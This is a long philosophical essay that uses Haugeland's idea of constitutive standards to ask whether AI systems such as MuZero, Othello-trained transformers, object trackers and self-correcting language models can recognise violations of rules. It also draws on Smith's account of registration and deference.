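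In an appendix, Schrittwieser and colleagues list the places where AlphaZero used the rules and MuZero does not. AlphaZero's simulator provided the legal moves at every position in the search tree, and the program masked (excluded) all others, whatever the network had predicted. MuZero masks illegal moves only at the root of the tree, the actual position on the board, where the program can get the legal moves from the game environment. The researchers explain that no mask is needed further down because the network soon learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. AlphaZero's search also stopped wherever a game had ended, while MuZero's can continue past the end.

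MuZero never plays an illegal move because a mask at the root, supplied by the environment and not learned by the network, rules such moves out. On their explanation, the network learned that certain moves never occur. It would presumably treat a legal move that never occurred in the training games the same way.

Neither AlphaZero nor MuZero has an excluded zone in Haugeland's sense. AlphaZero's mask keeps illegal moves out of its search, so the program never has occasion to recognise one and reject it. This makes illegal moves inconceivable for AlphaZero, not just impossible. Illegal positions can appear in MuZero's search, so its case depends on what happens when they do.

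Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained their own versions of MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the board. One game was Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins. The search tree they examined contained a stone on a point that was already occupied, and moves made after Black had won. In one continuation White completed a row of five after Black's win, and the estimate of who was winning did not change. Across 500 games the estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

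MuZero's original design trains the network to treat a finished game as a state that never changes, so its doing this does not show that it has grasped that moves after the end do not count. The decoded pictures also became blurry at invalid positions. Guei and colleagues attribute the blur to unfamiliarity, and the rest of their evidence supports this. They found similar blurring at legal positions from early in training, which differ from those the finished network usually encounters, and at positions the network had simulated twenty moves ahead. Because the blur also appears at positions that are merely unusual, it does not show that the network distinguishes invalid positions from valid ones. The search also continues from a blurred state as it would from any other. MuZero still plays well, apparently because its errors partly cancel when it averages over many continuations.

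### A board inside the network

MuZero receives the board as input. Other experiments test whether a network can work out a domain from descriptions alone, and the best known use Othello. Two players take turns putting discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line. The trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves. Its vocabulary had sixty tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc, and it never received the board, the rules or the information that the squares form a grid.

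One version of the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. When it was given the beginning of a new game, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for a version trained on about 140,000 championship games (minus those held back for testing) and 93.29% for an untrained network.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the position by using probes, which are small separate classifiers for reading some fact from a network's internal activity. Their probes classified each square as empty, black or white, and at the best layer they were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for a network with random parameters. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so Li and colleagues also altered the internal activity until the probe indicated a different disc on one square, then compared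 the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The alteration reduced the average number of errors per case, counting both missing legal moves and illegal ones included, from 2.68 to 0.12, which shows that the network was using its record of the board to predict moves.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network's record of the board was simpler in form than Li and colleagues had thought. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the network's activity, was about 75% accurate at classifying squares as black, white or empty, but 99.6% accurate at classifying them as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. Adding a single vector to the activity at each layer was then enough to flip a disc in this record, and cut the average number of errors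 from 2.72 to 0.10. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiments to seven language models and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision.

These experiments count heavily against the idea that a network trained on sequences can learn only which symbols tend to follow which. The Othello network has something that corresponds to the board, and its predictions depend on it. It is less clear whether the network always uses this to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves often appears at an earlier layer than the correct board. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough.

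One part of Li and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing for an excluded zone. In 1,000 of their cases, the altered board was one that no sequence of legal moves could produce, like the chess position with a white bishop stuck behind its own pawns. The network predicted the right moves for these boards too, with an average of 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the alteration. It could therefore handle impossible positions, which is half of what Haugeland asked for. But it made slightly fewer errors on them than on boards that legal play could reach (an average of 0.12), and nothing in the results suggests that it marked them as impossible. It had no way to reject a board, though, because its only outputs are the sixty squares.

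In one example that Li and colleagues display, the network did undo an alteration. The layer after the first edit restored the disc to its original colour, and the change lasted only once they had repeated it at later layers. But the network still had the unaltered list of moves, and recomputing the disc's colour from that list would undo the edit whether or not the new position was possible. So the restoration need not be the repair of a violation, although it looks like one.

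### Streets and planets

Predicting legal moves is a weaker test than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the grid is full. Any column that still has room is a legal move. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random will pick a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

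Their stricter tests look at longer continuations. For compression, a network should permit exactly the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same situation, and for distinction, it should permit some different continuation after two histories that lead to different situations. They applied both tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes randomly varied to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering. In the table below, precision is the share of the differences the network implies that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that it captures.

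| Training routes | Valid next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with variation | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random wandering | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new journeys. But when Vafa and colleagues forced it off its chosen route at a random 1% of turns, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69%, and with detours at 10% of turns it fell below one in ten. The network trained on random wandering was much more robust to detours, producing valid journeys 74% of the time even when three-quarters of the turns were detours.

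They also drew the map implied by this sturdier network's directions. Some of its streets ran in a different direction from their labels, and some would have to pass over others. As a check, they added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just occasional slips by a system with the right map. A street has to join two fixed places, and nothing in the network's behaviour enforced that constraint.

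The Othello results depended on the training data in a similar way. The network trained on random games passed the stricter tests, while the one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as its moves were replaced with other legal ones. Expert games and shortest routes cover only a narrow part of what the rules allow, so a network trained on them can do well by learning regularities in what experts or taxi drivers usually do rather than the standards set by the rules.

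Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later studied this question in physics, where Newton's laws can serve as constitutive standards for things with mass. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received only the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals, and learned to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

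Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, from their geometry, without Newton's concept of force. To see which of the two the network resembled, the researchers trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law this is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They then used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the network's answers. It produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all of them were nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

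The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, because the other model was given the planet's mass, m₂, while the network had only positions. A planet's mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so positions reveal little about m₂. That could explain errors about mass, but it less easily explains why distance is missing from three of the five formulas, since distance can be calculated from the positions.

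In the same work, Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to output the whole board. The output boards were often wrong, but they frequently had the same legal moves as the correct boards. When networks learned other new tasks from a few examples, they also tended to treat different boards with the same legal moves as alike. These findings need not contradict the earlier probing results, because a network may contain a record of the board and use it to predict moves without relying on it when learning something new. But a player who holds discs to the rules of Othello would keep track of the same discs whether choosing a move or counting which colour is ahead.

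The orbit network did not hold planets to Newton's standards, because it had no single relation between mass, distance and force. It could still have held them to other standards. An astronomer of Kepler's time who knew nothing of gravitation could insist that planets follow ellipses and distrust a measurement that put one somewhere else. The network's accuracy on lawful orbits cannot show whether it does anything comparable. Testing this would require showing it a planet that leaves its orbit for no reason, then checking whether it bases later predictions on the stray position or discounts it as a bad reading.

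### Rare or impossible

There is a mathematical reason why ordinary predictions cannot settle the matter. A language model gives each possible token i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential function is always greater than zero, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero. Training lowers the scores of illegal moves, but each further reduction improves the loss less. If a network gives illegal moves a total probability of ε, this adds −ln(1 − ε) to the loss, which is roughly ε for small values. Once that total is one in ten thousand, removing illegal moves completely would reduce the loss by only about 0.0001.

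When Vafa and colleagues tested the taxi networks, they therefore had to choose a threshold, and counted a turn as permitted if the network gave it a probability above 1%. They tried other thresholds too, but in each case the researchers themselves set the line between permitted and forbidden turns.

None of this prevents a network from holding a standard. On Haugeland's account, illegal moves have to be conceivable, and a chess player may well think there is a small chance of seeing one. But the player responds differently to an illegal move than to an equally rare legal one, which a regularity alone would not lead anyone to do.

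Li and colleagues' Othello network offers a way to look for this difference. Othello has four legal opening moves, C5, D6, E3 and F4. To check that the network was not just reproducing memorised games, Li and colleagues trained a version on 20 million games that never began with C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The moves this version rated most probable were still illegal only 0.02% of the time. C5 is a legal opening and the corner square A1 is an illegal one, but training pushes the probability of both towards zero because neither occurred as an opening in the training games. If the network held openings to the rules of Othello, its responses to a game that starts with C5 and a game that starts with A1 should differ in some detectable way.

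The published error rate does not show this, because it records only whether the network's highest-ranked move was legal. Since the network outputs only squares, researchers would have to look for the difference in its internal activity, perhaps with a probe trained to tell legal games from illegal ones. They would also have to test the probe on legal openings absent from the network's training data, because it might detect only unfamiliarity, like the blur in MuZero's decoded boards.

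## Skills for recognising objects and skills for detecting error

If a probe could tell legal Othello games from illegal ones, it would show that a network contains information about whether a game is legal. On Haugeland's account, the system must also use that information to notice when something is wrong with what it has recognised. He treated this as a separate skill from recognition.

### How the two skills depend on each other

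According to *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, the mundane skills of chess include recognising and moving the pieces, telling a diagonal move from a straight one, seeing that one's king is in check and coping with the other players. A player who sees a bishop slide along a row uses a mundane skill to recognise the move and a constitutive skill to tell that it breaks the rules.

Constitutive skills depend on mundane ones because nobody can judge a bishop's move without first seeing which piece it is and where it went. Haugeland argued that mundane skills also depend on constitutive ones, because nobody could tell which pieces are where if there were no chess pieces, and there are chess pieces only because players can apply the game's standards in practice. A pigeon that learned to peck at pictures of bishops would sort the same shapes as a chess player, but nothing it did would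 depend on how bishops move, so on Haugeland's account it would not recognise them as bishops. The same goes for a network that has only learned to label photographs of chess sets.

Haugeland described constitutive skills as monitoring skills for detecting incompatibilities among mundane findings. A test, in his sense, needs at least two exercises of mundane skills and one of a constitutive skill.

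### One deer and two cows

The walker who took a distant cow for a deer raises the disjunction problem again. If "deer" means whatever the walker's mundane skills respond to, it should mean "deer or distant cow". Some philosophers respond that only certain exercises of the skill determine the meaning, such as those that explain why evolution preserved it. Others appeal to the rest of the community, but then the whole community could never be wrong at once. Haugeland instead relied on the standard that deer do not turn into cows.

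A calculation shows what the standard contributes. The walker looks at the same animal three times and finds a deer, then a cow, then a cow again. Each look is right 90% of the time, the errors are independent, and a deer and a cow were equally likely at the start. If deer do not turn into cows, the animal was the same kind of thing throughout:

P(deer, cow, cow | it is a cow) = 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081

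P(deer, cow, cow | it is a deer) = 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009

The odds are 9 to 1 that it is a cow, so the first finding was probably a mistake. Haugeland said that findings can "gang up on" an isolated one in this way.

Without the standard, what the animal was at one look may be unrelated to what it is at the next, so each finding is evidence only about the moment it was made. The animal was 90% likely to be a deer at the first look, and a hundred later findings that it is a cow would not change that probability.

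In intermediate cases, the animal has some probability q of changing from one kind to the other between looks. If q is 0.01, the probability that it was a cow at the first look is about 0.83. If q is 0.1, that probability falls to about 0.45, and the walker should keep the original finding that it was a deer. Someone who thinks such changes are merely uncommon might also raise q each time one seems to happen, until the findings no longer constrain each other. This is why Haugeland wanted the skills to be resilient. He wrote that "all 'testing' is a farce" without resilience.

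The arithmetic does not solve the disjunction problem by itself, because calling each look 90% reliable already assumes that saying "deer" of a distant cow is an error. If the word meant "deer or distant cow", the first report would have been true and the later ones would not conflict with it. On Haugeland's account, which meaning the word has depends on what the walker does next. A walker using the wider meaning would have nothing to take back, since a distant cow is a nearby cow once somebody approaches it, whereas a walker who withdraws the report is using "deer" in a way that excludes cows.

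This works only for things the walker can sometimes tell apart. If some other species looked exactly like deer from every distance, none of the walker's findings would conflict, and nothing would show that "deer" excluded that species. Haugeland could reply that people can acquire further mundane skills, such as comparing the animals' DNA, and hold the new findings to the same standards. But then what a word excludes depends partly on skills its users are ready to develop, not just on those they have.

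### An object tracker

Software that follows cars through a video makes a similar comparison many times a second. In a common design, a trained network called a detector finds the cars in each frame. Another component predicts where each car should be from its earlier motion, and discards a detection that is too far from the prediction. In one dimension, it discards the detection if

|z − ẑ| > kσ

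where z is the detected position, ẑ is the predicted position, σ is the typical size of the error and k is a number that engineers choose, often about 3. Take a car that travels at 20 metres per second while the camera records ten frames a second. The tracker expects it two metres further on in each frame. If σ is half a metre and a detection puts the car forty metres further on, the tracker discards that detection and keeps following the car along its expected path.

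The detector's outputs resemble mundane findings, and the comparison resembles a constitutive skill for detecting violations of the standard that physical things do not jump from place to place. The tracker is also resilient, since it continues after one bad frame. So it is not obvious what, if anything, it lacks.

The comparison measures only how unexpected a detection is. If a lorry hit the car from behind and pushed it further than the threshold allows, the tracker would discard the true detection just as it would an impossible one. Engineers could reduce the problem by basing the threshold on what is physically possible for a car.

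The tracker also does nothing to find out what went wrong. If a reflection in a shop window causes a false detection of a car every morning, the tracker may discard it every morning. If detections keep appearing in the unexpected place, a typical tracker eventually ends the old track and starts a new one, as though one car had vanished and another had appeared. This is just as impossible as the jump that the tracker avoids recording. Haugeland thought that people would dismiss as unreal any supposed things that popped in and out of existence.

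Part of what the software lacks is an ability to repair its own skills. Engineers could make it save its discarded detections and retrain the detector on them, so that the standard gradually corrects the mundane skill. But repairs can make things worse. Some trackers respond to repeated mismatches by increasing σ, which lets more errors through if the detector is at fault. If somebody bumps the camera, every car seems to jump at once, and retraining the detector would be a mistake. A good repair requires finding out which part has failed, for instance by checking whether the buildings seemed to jump as well.

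Haugeland's definition of a constitutive skill does not mention repair, which is part of commitment, so the tracker has at least a crude constitutive skill. It lacks the ability to use a violation to locate a fault, but a trained system could in principle learn to do that.

### Know-how in neural networks

The tracker recognises objects and checks for errors in separate components, but many trained networks have no such division. Haugeland's essay "Representational Genera", from around 1990, discusses what these networks contain. Roth's *Haugeland on Representational Genera* explains that Haugeland distinguished kinds of representation by their contents. The sentence "The Earth is round" identifies an object and a property, whereas a silhouette of the Earth represents only a pattern of light and dark from some point of view. Haugeland then considered whether distributed representations, which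 are spread across many units of a network, form another kind.

In *Making Common Sense*, Browning suggests that networks represent skills or know-how. His example is table tennis, where a player has to connect the look of a spinning ball and a particular swing of the bat with an effective return, too quickly for conscious thought. He describes a network that drives on a motorway in the same way. It encodes which visual patterns call for braking, turning or keeping the same speed, but nothing inside it looks like a car or describes one. Networks therefore "condense recognition and response into the same act".

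Browning also gives the example of a deer on a motorway. Deer are so rare there that the network probably has no distinct representation of them. With luck, it will group the deer with other obstacles and brake. Braking is the right response, but the disjunction problem returns, because the network's state corresponds to a deer or anything else in the way. Nothing the network does afterwards would show that it had mistaken one for the other.

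Browning uses the idea to argue that common sense is a collection of skills rather than a store of facts. His main evidence is two networks that OpenAI released in 2021: CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, and DALL-E, which produces images from descriptions. Haugeland had thought that moving between images and descriptions required a familiarity with the world that machines lacked. The networks' success counts against that view, although Browning hesitates to credit them with common sense because their task is so narrow.

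This kind of know-how is a good candidate for a mundane skill, but it is not a constitutive one. If a system recognises something and responds to it in a single act, it has no separate finding to check. The network would need further know-how for checking its own findings. This could also be distributed. An experienced chess player may feel that a position looks wrong before working out which rule it breaks.

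### Habits and intelligent skills

In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished habits from intelligent skills. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, apply his distinction to AI. They start with properties such as fragility, which a vase does nothing to acquire. Agents, by contrast, acquire abilities through practice, adjusting what they do in response to feedback. Some abilities, such as reciting the alphabet, are habits that produce much the same performance each time. Others, such as mountaineering, are skills, and a skilled agent modifies each performance in light of earlier ones.

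Kasirzadeh and McGeer argue that rule-based programs have only properties of the first sort. A rule-based chess program, for example, will not develop a reply to a strategy that keeps beating it. Reinforcement learning systems do acquire abilities, because they improve by acting and receiving rewards or penalties. The simpler ones have something like habits, and the more advanced ones have some of the flexibility of skills. But their abilities differ from human ones in that engineers can copy them whole into another machine, they do not fade without practice, and they may fail in conditions only slightly different from those of training.

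The line between the two kinds of system is less sharp than this suggests. Arthur Samuel's draughts program, from the early days of AI, adjusted its evaluation of positions through play. Once engineers have fixed a trained network's parameters, it learns no more from its defeats than the chess program does. Ryle's skilled agent is still learning, and a fixed network can meet that description only to the extent that it adapts within a task, as language models do when they use a correction from earlier in a conversation.

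Ryle said that a skilled agent is ready "to detect and correct lapses". Whether this is a constitutive skill depends on the sort of lapse. A chess player who notices that they have blundered away their queen has found a fault in their play, although every move was legal. A player who notices that the queen is on a square it could not have reached has found a violation of the standards. Rewarding a system for winning discourages blunders, but it need not teach the system to recognise impossible positions, since the system may never meet one in training.

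### Errors a system answers for

Kasirzadeh and McGeer think an agent with skills in the full sense could explain its performance by giving reasons, and would therefore be answerable for it. They leave open whether any artificial system can do this. Toribio uses answerability to separate two kinds of error. In "mindless misrepresentation", a system makes a mistake it is not responsible for, as when a bird rejects a harmless yellow butterfly. In a "cognitive error", the system should have known better.

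Toribio illustrates cognitive error with a logician called Joe, who knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned from a reliable source that Paris is larger than St Louis. Joe then asserts that St Louis is larger than London. His existing beliefs rule this out, and other people can fairly ask him for his reasons. His mistake doesn't depend on anything he might do in St Louis, such as allowing too much time to cross it.

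Some human errors are unlike Joe's. Toribio cites the trial in Sudan of Ngok Keir, who heard a noise in a field and threw his spear at what he took to be a monkey, killing a woman who was cutting grain. Monkeys often came to the field, and the court found him not guilty. His mind was working properly and he had made a real mistake, but the court did not hold him responsible for it.

Toribio concludes that evolutionary theories of content can explain only mindless misrepresentation, because they define error as failure at a task. Much the same is true of a system whose only measure of success is a reward. A driving network that brakes for a shadow has failed at its task, but it makes little sense to say the network should have known better.

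A language model that made Joe's assertion would be harder to classify. The conversation could contain the two facts that rule the assertion out, and the model could give reasons when asked, but those reasons may have little to do with the error. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how six frontier models judge an author's age, found that a model's explanation of its mistake can fail to match its accuracy and confidence in separate sessions. People also invent explanations for their mistakes, so this finding does not put language models in the same class as the bird. But a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a model has found its error. Experiments in which a model has to find and correct the error provide better evidence.

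### Whether language models find their own errors

In 2023 Huang and colleagues found that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without outside feedback. Critics also showed that some reported successes had relied on giving the model information about which answers were right. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), work from 2024 suggested that models could repair an error if told where it was, but could not find it themselves.

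More recent results depend heavily on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to answer questions and then revise their answers without any feedback. The largest gains came on satisfiability problems, in which the model must make each variable true or false so that a logical formula is true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from correct to incorrect.

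On multiple-choice reasoning questions, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so it was revising without reliably telling right answers from wrong ones. In a word game, it changed its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored slightly worse. The satisfiability results are closer to what Haugeland described, because the formula states explicit requirements that an answer must meet. Part of the gain on those problems may still come from having a second attempt, since the experiment had no condition in which the models simply solved each problem again.

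Stronger models sometimes correct a smaller share of their errors than weaker ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The proposed explanation is that a stronger model's remaining errors are deeper. A model that already gets the easy questions right has fewer easy errors left, so a low correction rate need not mean it is worse at checking.

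In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) look for a mechanism. They start by noting that if a system's confidence comes entirely from the process that picked its answer, the chosen answer will always have the highest confidence, and the system can never conclude that it was wrong. To detect an error, it needs an evaluation at least partly independent of that process. Haugeland's monitoring skills need the same independence.

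In one experiment, the model Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 general-knowledge questions. It was then shown each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and allowed to try again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. When it rejected a wrong answer, it nearly always gave a different one, but only about a third of these new answers were right.

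Kumaran and colleagues then examined the model's activity just after the end of each answer, before any request to check it. A probe of this activity was much better than the model's stated confidence at predicting which errors the model would later reject. To test whether the model used this information, they scrambled the answer inside the network, which almost abolished the model's ability to detect errors. Restoring the activity at only the position just after the answer recovered about 74% of that ability. Gemma therefore evaluates its own answers, and the evaluation can be negative. But it evaluates whether an answer fits the question, and this could depend on familiarity rather than on any standard that the answer violates.

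A model may also have the ability to find an error and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished response, and measured how often the model still reached the correct answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own would have a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so in most cases the models had the necessary knowledge. These errors were planted, however. When Tsui took errors that models had really made and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

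Tsui traced the blind spot to training data. Most collections of example responses contain almost no cases in which the writer makes a mistake and then corrects it. Training one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot. When an error was planted in its own response, Qwen3-32B still reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases with its reasoning mode off and 89.4% with it on. The 2023 results are therefore a poor guide to current systems, most of which reason in this way.

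Training a model to solve problems and training it to check solutions can have different effects. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained some copies of three small models to solve mathematics problems and other copies only to judge whether their own solutions were correct. They then tested how accurately each copy judged solutions written by another model:

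| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

In the two smaller models, learning to solve problems barely improved checking or made it worse. The difference almost disappeared in the largest model, so the pattern may not hold for much bigger ones. Copies trained only to check solved problems about as well as copies trained to solve them, averaging 38.4% against 38.9% for the largest model. This fits Haugeland's point that constitutive skills depend on mundane ones, since a model can hardly learn to judge solutions without learning something about how to produce them. But his claim that mundane skills depend on constitutive ones does not imply that every good solver is a good checker. The smaller models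 could learn to solve problems without learning to check because a separate program compared their answers with an answer key.

### When a separate program does the checking

In mathematics, a program can check every step of an argument as well as the final answer. Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released it on November 20, 2026 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

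Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. This is what a constitutive skill is supposed to do, and the kernel does it far more reliably than a person could over 17 million lines. But it has almost none of the other abilities Haugeland described. When it rejects a step, it does not search for a better one. It also cannot check whether a statement written in Lean expresses the Riemann hypothesis. If somebody had defined the relevant function wrongly, the kernel could have accepted a valid proof of a different theorem.

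A model that works with a proof checker can supply some of what the kernel lacks. It proposes steps, reads the error messages and rewrites the steps the kernel rejects. The pair has an excluded zone, because the model can write an invalid step but the kernel will reject it. The constitutive skill arguably belongs to the pair. The proof alone does not show how much of that skill the model has, since a model that was poor at spotting invalid steps could still succeed by trying different steps until the kernel accepted them.

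Researchers could find out by removing the checker. They could plant an invalid step in a proof and ask the model to continue, as Tsui did with arithmetic. They could also include unusual but valid steps to control for unfamiliarity. In another test, they could give the model a faulty checker that accepts a proof that 0 = 1. A mathematician would conclude that the checker was broken, because the result conflicts with too much else. A model that reached the same conclusion and looked for the fault would be applying the standards of mathematics to the checker as well as to the proof.

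Relying on a checker does not in itself count against a model. Astronomers rely on telescopes, and no mathematician could read 17 million lines of proof. The constitutive skill depends on whether the user can tell when the instrument has gone wrong. For the Riemann proof, people guarded against this by running several independent checks. If one program had made an error, its result would probably have disagreed with the others, just as mistakenly identifying an animal as a deer once conflicts with identifying it as a cow twice.

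## Telling an object from its description

The walker who identified an animal as a deer on the first look and as a cow on the next two could correct the first finding only because it was the same animal each time. If a deer had run off and a cow had taken its place, all three findings would have been right. The walker therefore has to keep track of one particular animal. The description "the animal in the field" is not enough, because different animals can fit it at different times.

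Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist strongly influenced by Haugeland, made this ability central to his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that a genuinely intelligent system must take an object to be an object, which includes telling it apart from any description of it. The system must also know that appearances can differ from reality, and defer to the world over its representation when the two conflict.

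### Registration and deference

Smith used "registration" to mean making sense of the world as containing certain things. London Review of Books' *Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate* describes his comparison of a map of the islands in Georgian Bay, Ontario, with an aerial photograph. On the map, the islands have sharp edges. The photograph also shows the land under the water, and it is hard to tell where each island ends or how many there are. Anyone counting them has to decide which outcroppings are big enough to count as islands. Smith concluded that intelligence has to achieve the division of the world into distinct objects, whereas programmers gave early AI programs their objects ready-made.

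It doesn't follow that people can draw the map however they like. A skipper whose chart shows open water may still hit a rock, and will then correct the chart. Smith called this attitude deference. A system defers if it treats any mismatch between its representation and the world as an error in the representation.

People can defer in this way about their categories too. One standard medical terminology classes arteries as soft tissue, so it counts an aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, as a disorder of soft tissue. Doctors can work around such oddities because they understand that the scheme is imperfect.

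Registration also requires some distance between a system and its object. Toribio (1999), in *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux*, explains this with an imaginary plant from Smith's book *On the Origin of Objects* (1996). An ordinary sunflower follows the sun because the light acts on it. Smith's "super-sunflower" keeps turning when the sun disappears, so it is better placed when the sun comes back. While the sun is out of sight, the plant's movement may not match the sun's, and the plant may end up pointing the wrong way. Smith thought that this break in the connection makes error possible. It also means that the plant has to maintain the alignment, since the sun keeps moving regardless of what the plant does.

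Software that tracks cars resembles the super-sunflower if it keeps predicting a car's position while a lorry hides the car. But if a similar car comes out from behind the lorry at the expected moment, the software will continue the old track with the new car, because it follows whichever car is where it predicted.

### The stick in the slot

Smith made the same point with a computer and a USB stick:

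1. A user puts a stick into slot A and clicks a button that tells the computer to copy a file to the stick in that slot.
2. Just before the computer obeys, a trickster pulls out the stick and inserts another.
3. The computer copies the file to the trickster's stick.
4. Nothing in the computer marks this outcome as different from the one the user wanted.

Smith denied that the computer was directed at the user's stick, even though it would normally have copied the file there. He argued that the computer cannot distinguish the description "what is in the drive" from the particular object that fits the description at a given moment. Drossbucket's 2022 review, *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes the passage.

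Let S(t) be whatever stick is in slot A at time t. The user clicks at t₁ and the computer copies at t₂:

the user means S(t₁)

the computer writes to S(t₂)

If nobody touches the slot, the user's stick and the stick in the slot are the same. The copy then succeeds whether or not the computer could have told one stick from another, so ordinary successes are no evidence that it was dealing with the user's stick in particular. After the swap, the computer still follows its instruction to write to whatever is in the slot, though the user will say that the file went to the wrong stick. As with the drink machine in Panama, this is a mistake only relative to what somebody wanted from the machine.

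With a real computer, the trickster would often have to do more than swap one stick for another. Operating systems usually detect when somebody removes a stick, and many sticks have a serial number that the computer can read.

### Why more sensors would not be enough

Suppose engineers add a camera, and the computer checks the serial number as well. The computer can now tell more sticks apart by using a longer description, such as "the black stick in slot A with a scratched cap and the serial number 4471". But a trickster who copies the number and the scratch will have a stick that fits this description too. More sensors would make the stick harder to copy, but a close enough copy would still fit the description.

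Smith pointed out that the computer might not be able to detect any difference between the two sticks at the moment of copying. One of them is the right stick because the user put it in, and a sensor that responds only to the stick's present state can't detect that past event.

Smith was arguing here against relying on the "4E" (embodied, embedded, extended and enacted) movement, which explains intelligence through a system's interaction with its surroundings. He considered the movement important but insufficient, because a system can interact only with what is causally present. Representations are for dealing with things that are not causally present, and in his view a vast network of social practices holds systems accountable to those things.

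The way police handle evidence is one such practice. An officer seals a knife in a numbered bag, and everyone who takes the bag signs for it. If the log has a two-day gap, a court may doubt that this is the knife from the scene, even though it looks the same and the number matches. The records connect the knife in the bag to the one found at the scene, and the people who use them understand that the bag could contain a different knife that looks the same.

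A camera that filmed the slot continuously would record the swap, but the recording would help only if the computer used it to check whether the stick in the slot was the same one as before. To do that, the computer would have to represent the user's stick as something that could now be elsewhere, such as in the trickster's pocket.

### An agent that checks a file

Agents built on language models can now keep records and consult them later. Suppose one analyses measurements for a laboratory. On Monday it reads a file called "results" and records where the data came from, along with the file's hash. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and in practice files with different contents have different hashes. On Tuesday the agent finds a file with the same name in the same place, but with a different hash. It stops to ask the laboratory and learns that a colleague saved another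 experiment's data under the old name. It then recovers Monday's file from a backup.

This agent does something that Smith's computer could not. Tuesday's file fits the description "the file called 'results'", and the agent treats it as the wrong file anyway. But a hash is only a further description, and comparing hashes does not always give the right answer:

| What happened | Hash matches the agent's record? | Same file as on Monday? |
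|---|---|---|
| A colleague saved other data under the old name | No | No |
| The laboratory corrected a typing error in the file | No | Yes |
| Somebody replaced the file with an exact copy | Yes | No |
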